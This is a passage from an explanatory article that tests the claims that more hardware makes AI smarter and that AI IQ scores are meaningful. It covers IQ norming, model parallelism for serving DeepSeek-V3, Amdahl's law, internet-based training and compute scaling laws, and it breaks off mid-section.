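# Whether More Hardware Makes an AI System Smarter, and What AI IQ Scores Measure

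## What the two claims say, and the terms they use

Two claims about artificial intelligence (AI) are common in business and the press. One is that an AI system grows smarter as it gets more computers, and the other is that a human IQ score can express how smart it has become. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, combined the two in a February 2017 speech at the Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's yearly trade show. Son said computers would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years, against 100 for the average human. He also said the number of "brain cells" in chips would pass the number of neurons in a human brain as early as 2018, according to a Reuters report that Fortune published as *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017). Son gave this vision as the reason SoftBank had recently paid $32 billion for the chip designer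 ARM.

By "brain cells" Son meant transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, and Total Telecom (2017) reported the threshold as 30 billion of them. Slides that SoftBank (2015) had published more than a year earlier plot the same curve, with 3 billion transistors in 2010, 30 billion in 2018 and 3 quadrillion in 2040, a millionfold rise in 30 years. Son argued that transistors and neurons are both binary, since each is either on or off. The number of neurons in the human brain has not changed for thousands of years, so Son reasoned that a chip with a million times more switches should be smarter. Sabin, in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*, pointed out that the brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons, not 30 billion. Son was not worried about the exact number, and the larger count would delay the crossing by only a little more than two years, because a millionfold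 rise in 30 years means a doubling every 18 months.

A chip's transistor count limits how much it can calculate per second but doesn't determine which program it runs, and without a program it can't answer any questions. The press accounts of the speech include no calculation that gets from a million times more transistors to an IQ of 10,000. They also disagree on how that IQ compares with the average human's. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, wrote that it would be 1,000 times higher, while Architosh's *ARM says “Brain Cells” in Chips Will Surpass Neurons in Humans* gave 100 times, which matches 10,000 divided by the average IQ of 100.

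Son has kept the figure of 10,000 but changed what he uses it to measure. *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans win Nobel Prize* (Lee and Hotham, 2025) reported that in December 2025 Son told South Korea's president that advanced AI would be "10,000 times smarter than us", a gap like that between a human brain and a goldfish's. Fortune (2026) still attached the same multiple to Son's plans in June 2026. By then, according to Quartz (2026), Son expected superintelligence within two years and based his argument on AI models that design their own successors rather than on transistors.

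In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, put the hardware claim more carefully. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. If so, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and a millionfold increase adds six times that amount. This is a far more modest claim than a millionfold gain in intelligence, though the essay gives no unit for measuring the increases.

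### Hardware, training and inference

A large AI system runs on a cluster, a group of computers joined by a fast network. Each computer in the cluster is a node. (Writers on neural networks also use "node" for an artificial neuron, which is a calculation inside a model.) A node usually holds several AI chips, most often graphics processing units, or GPUs. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, explains that GPUs differ from a laptop's ordinary processor by performing many calculations at the same time. Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, do similar work with a more specialized design.

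Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note three uses of "compute": the resources that AI development and deployment require, the rate at which a processor calculates, and the chips themselves. The most useful sense for judging the effect of extra hardware is an amount: the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, that a job takes. This amount is speed multiplied by time, so a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second performs 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> in an hour. Likewise, 4,000 nodes working for one hour can supply the same compute as 40 nodes working for 100 hours. A bigger cluster supplies more compute when its machines run for as long as the smaller one did and have work to do.

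The chips run a model. Today's models are layered networks of artificial neurons, and the strength of each connection is a stored number called a weight. Training sets the weights. Developers feed the model a vast number of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The basic training task for a language model is to predict the next token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and broadest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Further rounds of training then refine the model for particular uses. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again.

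Inference is the use of a trained model to get answers. When a person asks for help planning a trip, the chips pass the words of the request through the model's fixed weights and produce the reply token by token. This does not change the weights, so adding machines to a cluster that only does inference does not change the model. Extra hardware can produce better answers only through new training or a different use of the same weights, such as letting the model write out more intermediate steps before it replies.

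A model is also different from a system. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Connecting a search engine or a calculator can improve a system without changing any of its weights. So "the AI got smarter after the upgrade" may be true for reasons unrelated to the number of chips.

### Four things "smarter" can mean

Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model that replied without intermediate reasoning answered "sugar cube". A model that first went through several candidates, including a pencil and a candle, answered "coffee beans". The second answer is better because it is correct and the first is wrong.

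Faster hardware might let the model without reasoning produce "sugar cube" in a tenth of the time, but the answer would still be wrong. With extra machines, a hundred copies of that model can serve a hundred times as many people, but they will give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks that question.

Finally, more hardware can make a previously impossible task possible. A model whose weights need more memory than one node has may not run on that node, but may run comfortably on ten. Speed sometimes has the same effect. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather becomes useful when the time to compute it falls from two days to an hour.

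Everyday talk about smarter AI mixes up the speed, quantity, and quality of answers. A company that enlarges its data center a hundredfold and then serves a hundred times as many customers has shown that it can produce more answers, but this is not evidence that the answers are better. IQ tests mostly measure the quality of answers, and to some degree speed, since many include timed tasks. They do not measure quantity, so the scores of a hundred people with an IQ of 100 cannot be added up to an IQ of 10,000.

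### How testers arrive at an IQ score

IQ originally stood for "intelligence quotient". Psychologists divided a person's mental age (the age at which the average person does equally well on the test) by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like the average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 200. By the same formula, a 30-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have to perform like the average 3,000-year-old.

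That formula is obsolete. Russell Warne, chief scientist of the test publisher Riot IQ, explained in a December 2025 guide that a modern IQ score shows where a person stands relative to a norm sample, a large group of people who took the same test under controlled conditions. The group should match the wider population in age, education, region and other relevant respects, because otherwise the scores are misleading.

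The calculation begins with a raw score, such as the number of questions a person got right. The publisher compares it with the norm sample to find the person's rank, meaning the share of the sample that scored lower. The rank then becomes a position on the bell curve, or normal distribution, and the unit of that position is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread in a group. If *z* is the number of SDs by which the person lies above the mean, then

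IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Suppose that a test has 60 questions, that the norm sample averages 36 right answers with an SD of 8, and that the raw scores follow a bell curve. Someone with 52 right answers is 16 above the mean, or 2 SDs. So *z* is 2 and the IQ is 130. Someone with 28 right answers has a *z* of −1 and an IQ of 85. About 68 percent of people fall between 85 and 115, and about 95 percent between 70 and 130. Further out, the bell curve thins very quickly:

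| IQ | SDs above the mean | Share of people above it | About one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 0.003% | 31,600 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 0.0000000013% | 76 billion |

Son used an IQ of 200, shown in the last row, as the mark of a human genius. That score is so rare on the modern scale that the curve predicts nobody reaches it in a world of a little over 8 billion people.

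Publishers' norm samples are too small to measure scores that high. In a sample of 2,000, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149, and any higher score is an extrapolation. The test also has a maximum score. On the imaginary test with 60 questions, a perfect paper is 3 SDs above the mean and earns 145. A machine that answered everything correctly in one second would get 145, and making it a million times larger would not raise its score. Even within the ordinary range, scores are approximate. Riot IQ gives a margin of error of 3.7 points either way for its full test and 5.6 for its short one.

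An IQ of 10,000 is 9,900 points above the mean, which is 660 standard deviations of 15 points each. On the bell curve, the chance that a person scores that high is one in a number with more than 94,000 digits, while the number of people who have ever lived has about twelve digits. No norm sample could include anyone who performs at that level, so the figure does not correspond to any performance. No test result could confirm or refute Son's forecast, so it would be wrong to call it too optimistic or too cautious.

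An IQ of 10,000 is 100 times the average score, but it would not make Son's machine 100 times as intelligent as the average person, because such ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Zero meters is no length, so a two-meter plank is twice as long as a one-meter plank in any unit. An IQ of zero is just a point 6.67 SDs below the mean, and nobody has shown that intelligence is absent there. The mean of 100 and the SD of 15 are conventions. If psychologists had chosen a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, someone who now scores 130 would score 700, which is 40 percent above average instead of 30, and Son's machine would score 66,500, or 133 times the average. The Celsius scale also lacks a true zero, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The phrase "10,000 times smarter" has no meaning until someone says what quantity is being multiplied.

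These limits also apply to the IQ scores that testers now report for AI models, and to any rate of IQ points per unit of compute derived from those scores.

### From 40 nodes to 4,000

To test the hardware claim, we can imagine a company that runs a trained language model on 40 nodes with eight GPUs each, or 320 chips in all, which is a realistic size for serving a large model to the public. The company then adds machines of the same type until it has 4,000 nodes, or 32,000 chips. Its hardware has grown by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

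By Son's reasoning, intelligence should rise because the number of transistors has multiplied by 100, though he does not say by how much. Under Altman's rule, intelligence rises by two equal steps at most, and only if the company puts a hundred times the resources into training and running its model. Turning on the new nodes does not change the model's weights or the quality of its answers, and 3,960 computers sit idle until an engineer gives them work.

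The engineers can use the added machines to split up the computation behind each answer, train a new model, let the old model reason for longer, have it attempt the same problem many times, or run many copies of it as a team. These options compete for hardware, since a node being used for training is not available to answer questions. They also differ in whether they produce better answers, faster answers or more answers, or make possible tasks that couldn't be done on 40 nodes.

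## Splitting one computation across many machines

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. They don't fit on one GPU, so even answering one user normally takes several GPUs working together. DeepSeek, which has published an unusually full account of how it runs the model, uses a standard unit of 40 nodes, the same size as the imaginary company's first cluster.

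### Why memory sets a minimum

To produce text quickly, a chip needs the weights in the fast memory attached to it. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB, so the eight H100s in a typical node have 640 GB, which is too little to hold the model. *Janus* (2025), a paper on running models of this kind, therefore gives two nodes, or 16 H100s, as the minimum. The later H200 has more memory, and *DeepSeek R1*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists a single node of eight H200s as the default for a sister model of the same size.

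Conversations take up memory too, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written instead of recomputing them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 70 kilobytes per token. A thousand users with 10,000 tokens each would fill about 700 GB, more than the weights do.

Using slower, cheaper memory greatly reduces the cost of the hardware needed to run a model. Zhao and colleagues note that the complete model can run on a $10,000 server with one consumer GPU, at nearly 20 tokens per second. That speed is enough for one person but far too slow for a public service.

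### Ways to divide a model

Engineers divide the work in several ways, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora*. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several chips, which work on it at the same time. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. Data parallelism runs full copies of the model, each on different data.

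Expert parallelism suits models with a "mixture of experts" design, such as DeepSeek-V3. Most layers of such a model contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses eight for each token, plus a shared expert that every token passes through. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are used for each token, but all 671 billion must be in memory because the next token may need different experts. The experts make up 93.7 percent of the model's memory, according to *Janus*, so it makes sense to spread them across the chips.

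Large services usually combine several of these methods. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, found that expert parallelism works best when many requests run at once, because the chips exchange data only before and after each block of experts.

### A serving unit of 40 nodes

A model first reads the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then writes the reply one token at a time, which is called decoding. DeepSeek runs the two phases on separate machines. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the smallest unit for prefill has 4 nodes with 32 GPUs, and the smallest for decoding has 40 nodes with 320 GPUs. Each GPU in the decoding unit holds one expert per layer. Of the 320 GPUs, 256 hold the different experts, and the other 64 hold the shared expert and duplicates of the busiest experts.

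When the model is about to write the next token of a reply, the latest token enters a layer as a list of about 7,000 numbers. The group of four GPUs handling that conversation first computes how the token relates to the earlier ones. A short calculation then scores the experts and picks eight. The group sends copies of the list to nine GPUs, eight with the chosen experts and one with the shared expert. Each runs its expert on the list and sends back a new one. The group combines the nine lists and passes the result to the next layer. After 61 layers, the model has a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, and the process repeats.

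This requires sending a lot of data between machines. Zhao and colleagues count one byte per number sent to the experts and two per number sent back. Nine copies of 7,000 numbers therefore take 189,000 bytes per layer, or about 11.5 million bytes over 61 layers, for a token that takes about five bytes to store as text.

The links between nodes then limit speed. Zhao and colleagues assumed that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time over a link of 50 GB per second. Exchanging data over this link takes 121 microseconds per layer, and a schedule that alternates between two groups of requests doubles this to 242. Across 61 layers, the total is 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. With the much faster links of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200.

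Beyond a certain point, faster links stop helping. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates that the larger version of the model needs one GB per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing speed. At that ratio, the chips can send data for some experts while they compute others, so computation becomes the bottleneck.

DeepSeek-V3 can fit on 16 H100s, but using 320 GPUs is more efficient. Chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory, and one reading can serve many tokens at once. Because only eight of the 256 experts are active for each token, the average expert processes one token in 32. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's 2025 overview of its service, explains that the unit must therefore gather a very large number of requests to keep every expert busy.

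The size of the unit is an engineering choice, and later designs vary widely. By the time of that overview, DeepSeek had reduced its decoding unit to 18 nodes with 144 GPUs. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a service on 12 nodes of eight H100s each, which produced 22,300 output tokens per second per node. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) reports a decoding unit of only 32 GPUs for a different model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) follows DeepSeek's original plan of one expert per processor, which takes hundreds of processors. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek separates the work further by giving image processing its own machines, so that it can add hardware to whichever phase needs more.

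### What 4,000 nodes add

The imaginary company's 4,000 nodes make 100 of DeepSeek's original decoding units. Prefill needs additional machines, and their number would have to grow in proportion. Each decoding unit holds a full copy of the model, and a simple program sends every incoming request to one of the units. Erdil (2025) points out in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that separate copies do not need to communicate once the requests have been handed out. The company can therefore answer about 100 times as many requests as it could with one unit, if it has enough customers.

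The answers are no better, since every unit runs the same weights, but a customer may get one sooner if requests had to wait on the old cluster. On many systems the wording can also vary slightly with the load, because the load can change the order in which numbers are added, and that order affects rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* removes one source of this variation by making the result for a token bit-for-bit identical regardless of its position in a batch of requests. There is no reason to expect such differences in wording to favor correct answers.

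DeepSeek added and removed capacity in this way every day. According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek's service ran on up to 278 nodes by day and fewer at night.

The larger cluster's 32,000 chips, at 80 GB each, could hold a model with thousands of times as many weights as DeepSeek-V3, but someone would have to train that model first.

### Strong scaling, weak scaling and Amdahl's law

Serving 100 times as many users in the same time is an example of weak scaling, in which the job grows with the number of machines. In strong scaling, the job stays the same and the extra machines are supposed to finish it sooner. Strong scaling is much harder, because almost every job has a part that machines cannot share.

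The computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. Let *f* be the fraction of the original running time that goes to work the machines can share, and let *N* be the factor by which their number grows. The shared part shrinks to *f*/*N* of the original time, while the rest, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. Hence

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

Suppose a job takes the 40 nodes 100 hours, and 95 of those hours are work that the machines can share. On 4,000 nodes, the 95 hours shrink to 0.95, but the other 5 remain. The job now takes 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times as fast with 100 times as many nodes. Even with infinitely many nodes it would take 5 hours, so the job can never run more than 20 times as fast.

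| Machines, as a multiple of the original number | Speed-up if *f* = 0.95 | Speed-up if *f* = 0.99 | Speed-up if *f* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91.0 | 500 |
| No limit | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

Weak scaling avoids this limit because the shared part of the job can grow. If the 4,000 nodes spend the same 100 hours on a larger job, with 5 hours on unshared work and 95 on shared work, the old cluster would need 5 + 95 × 100 = 9,505 hours to do that job. The 4,000 nodes therefore do about 95 times as much work in the same time. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this argument in 1988.

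Writing a reply is a poor candidate for strong scaling. The model needs each token before it can work out the next, so 1,000 machines cannot write one token each of a 1,000-token answer. Within a token, the layers must also run in order. (Reading a prompt is easier to share, because all its tokens are there from the start.)

Amdahl's formula is also too generous, since it treats communication as free. Erdil's simplest model of inference adds the cost. When *N* GPUs share every layer of a model, the time per token is roughly

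time = *R*/*N* + *c*(√*N* − 1)

Here *R* is the time one GPU would need to read all the weights from memory, and *c* is the network delays, which grow with the number of layers. Adding GPUs shrinks the first term but increases the second, so there is a best number of GPUs even if cost doesn't matter. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, Erdil puts the optimum at 26 H100s and the top speed at 234 tokens per second. The same formula gives about 155 tokens per second with 8 GPUs and about 160 with 104, so using four times the optimal number cuts the speed by about a third.

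The model is crude because it assumes short prompts, unlimited link capacity, and a worse network layout than very large groups of GPUs would use. Still, the fastest commercial service on Nvidia chips in Erdil's comparison ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of the theoretical maximum. Software can sometimes increase speed more than adding chips can. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast when a small extra module predicts the token after next and the main model checks the prediction.

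### Why scattered machines are worth less than a cluster

How fast a link transfers data depends on its bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its delay, the time before the first data arrive. Avraham and colleagues give typical figures. Chips in the same node exchange hundreds of GB per second, and nodes in the same cluster exchange tens of GB per second, with delays of a few microseconds. Over the internet, a machine gets hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of the bandwidth between nodes. A round trip takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, at least several thousand times as long as in a cluster.

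If DeepSeek spread its 40-node unit across 40 cities, data would have to make a round trip between GPUs and the experts in each of 61 layers. At 100 milliseconds per trip, the delays alone would add up to 6.1 seconds per token, while the theoretical limit in a cluster is 67 tokens per second. More bandwidth would not solve the problem, because light travels only about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber. A round trip between London and New York therefore takes at least 55 milliseconds.

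Splitting a model by layers helps, because each token then makes only a few hops between machines. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer project, does this and reaches up to 6 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but about a fortieth of Erdil's maximum for a model of the same size in a data center.

Distance matters far less when the machines do not need to exchange data. A hundred complete serving units in a hundred cities can handle about as many requests as a hundred units in one building, and may respond faster to people nearby. Distance slows jobs that need constant communication between machines, such as ordinary training.

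### Training over the internet

When training is split across many machines, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and works through different examples. After every step, the groups exchange the weight changes they computed, average them and apply the result, so that all copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until every group has finished, and one broken chip can stop the whole run. According to Avraham and colleagues, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s in a data center.

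Home internet connections are far too slow to train a large model with this method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

Developers get around this by having the sites communicate less. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites compare results. Other techniques send only the largest changes to the model, or round the changes to fewer digits. These methods make training less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000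 sites would need six times the compute of a central cluster for the same result.

The best-known early run produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Prime Intellect reports a compute utilization of 83 percent, which is the share of time the chips spent computing instead of waiting for data. The figure was 96 percent when all the machines were in the United States.

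*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model seven times as large, trained with less wasted time. About 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained separately for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which were compressed by a factor of more than 146. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a scoring system filtered out bad contributions.

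| Model | Weights | Machines | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes, 112 H100s | 83% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, at least 8 B200s each | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes over 40 days, mostly consumer GPUs | 63% of a data center's output for the same compute |

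The last figure uses a stricter measure than the other two. Avraham and colleagues, who trained Pluralis-8B, compared the tokens processed per unit of available compute with the same measure for a central H100 cluster. Utilization counts only waiting time, not any loss from less frequent exchange. Pluralis-8B was also harder to train because its participants had ordinary internet connections and came and went constantly, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. No participant held more than one of the model's seven parts.

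Covenant-72B can compete with older models trained in data centers. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, it got 67.1 percent right, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 was trained on different data, and nearly twice as much of it, so we can't tell from these scores how much the slow links affected Covenant-72B. Size alone is a poor guide to performance. Lidin and colleagues also tested an early version of Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model trained over the internet, and it scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would get.

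Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputed this in a press release, saying it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, over connections of one gigabit per second. It also promised to train the model again in public and release the weights.

Prime Intellect has moved away from training whole models over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion weights, it started from an existing model and used scattered machines to generate practice answers for further training. Slow links are adequate for this because the machines can work separately and only occasionally need a copy of the updated weights. For INTELLECT-3, with 106 billion weights, Prime Intellect (2025) used an ordinary cluster of 512 H200 GPUs in 64 interconnected nodes.

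In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the leading companies' largest training runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs over the internet. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold per year, against 5-fold for the largest runs overall, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers and small firms could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Big companies have the better option of connecting their own data centers with dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible training run across a dozen such sites, thousands of kilometers apart, that would draw 10 gigawatts of power.

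Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that even in a single cluster, moving data starts to hold back training runs above 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and that delays would block them altogether at about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Developers might raise both limits by having the machines process far more examples between exchanges of data.

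## Training a model with more compute

The imaginary company can use its 4,000 nodes to train a better model than the one it runs on 40. The improvement comes only from a new training run. An engineer usually starts the run, though an AI system with access to the cluster could too. The run takes weeks or months and requires a very large amount of text.

### How much compute a cluster supplies

The compute available for a training run is

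compute = number of chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is the maximum number of operations that one chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of this maximum that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100 percent, because chips wait for their memory and for each other. Suppose that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, that utilization is 40 percent, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Then

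40 nodes: 320 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

4,000 nodes: 32,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and training GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, according to philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). The 40 nodes could therefore supply GPT-3's compute in 27 days, and the 4,000 nodes could supply GPT-4's in 18 days. OpenAI needed longer because its chips were older. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

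A training run uses roughly six operations per weight for every token of text. Two are for predicting the next token, and four are for working out how to adjust the weight. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The 40 nodes could do this in 76 days. At the same utilization, the 4,000 nodes would finish in 18 hours, but the model would be the same. To get a better model, the company has to use the extra compute for more weights, more text or both.

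### Loss and the power law

Developers judge pre-training by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets "I really like", and the tester looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for this token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability was 50 percent and 2.30 if it was 10 percent. The model's loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens in the test text.

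In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which describes how the loss changed across models of very different sizes. They found a power law:

loss = *k* × compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

Here *k* is a constant. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, in this case about 11 percent.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss that remains | Reduction |
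|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 100 | 79% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% |

Going from 40 nodes to 4,000 would cut the loss by about 21 percent, for example from 2.0 to 1.59. In that example, the probability the model typically gives the correct token would rise from 13.5 to 20.4 percent.

The law assumes that the model and its training text grow along with the compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and beat a model with 280 billion weights trained with the same compute, because they trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text. Their results suggest using about 20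 tokens of text per weight. By that rule, the imaginary company should use its 40 nodes to train a model with about 90 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens, and its 4,000 nodes to train one with about 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. If it cannot find ten times as much text, it will gain less from having a hundred times as much hardware.

Hoffmann and colleagues also added a floor to the formula. If *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, then

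loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. For the company's two models, the formula gives losses of 1.92 and 1.80. The extra nodes reduce the total loss by only 6 percent, but they cut the avoidable part by about half, from 0.23 to 0.11. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore looks much less worthwhile when judged by the total loss than by the avoidable part.

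### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord argues from the total loss that AI scales poorly. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, an exponent of 0.05 means that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Doubling the accuracy then takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much compute. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but that power is rarely above 3. Ord adds that the 2022 results are even worse than a power law, since the loss falls more and more slowly.

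OpenAI's GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was visibly better than GPT-3, but each took about 70 times as much compute to train as the one before. Ord writes that in most fields, a method that needed such increases to make visible progress would count as a failure.

Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that each year compute was growing fourfold and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Effective compute, which counts both, was therefore growing about twelvefold a year. But Ord argues that better algorithms only lower the constant in the formula and don't improve its bad exponent.

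This reply may be too strong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help more as training runs get larger, which makes the whole curve steeper. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

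Ord does not conclude that scaling was a mistake. Companies could afford to spend thousands of times more than they had already spent, and the result might be a system that could do more than half of all human work. Profits may also grow much faster than accuracy. On this view, AI has improved quickly over time but slowly relative to the compute used. Ord thinks a far more efficient method may exist, because the human brain learns without reading the whole internet.

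The main objection to Ord's argument is that loss doesn't matter to users in itself, and small falls in loss have come with large gains in ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave figures for this in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The figures measure how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code before the later stages of training.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What models could do at that level |
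|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason productively in written steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |

The loss fell by 23 percent between the first row and the last. If the 2020 exponent also held for this code, that reduction would be equivalent to using about 200 times the compute. By Ord's measure, this is a small improvement for so much compute, but it separates the first ChatGPT from a system that does original mathematics. OpenAI also expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as the loss nears its unknown floor.

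However, the loss does not fully explain these abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objected that a correlation is easy to find when everything is improving over time. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper, is now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for success. That stage is also training, so it changes the weights and takes compute.

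Kaplan compared loss with an index that combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the numbers in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137.

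In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same loss, scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points per year, compared with 13.3 points per year for the best open models overall. So about half of the improvement came from something other than better text prediction, though Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

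### Compute and technique in 809 models

A direct comparison of compute with test scores avoids the question of what the loss means. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated the training compute of each from its weights and tokens, and looked up its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They then fitted a formula with four parts:

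log-odds of the score = compute + release period + company + remainder

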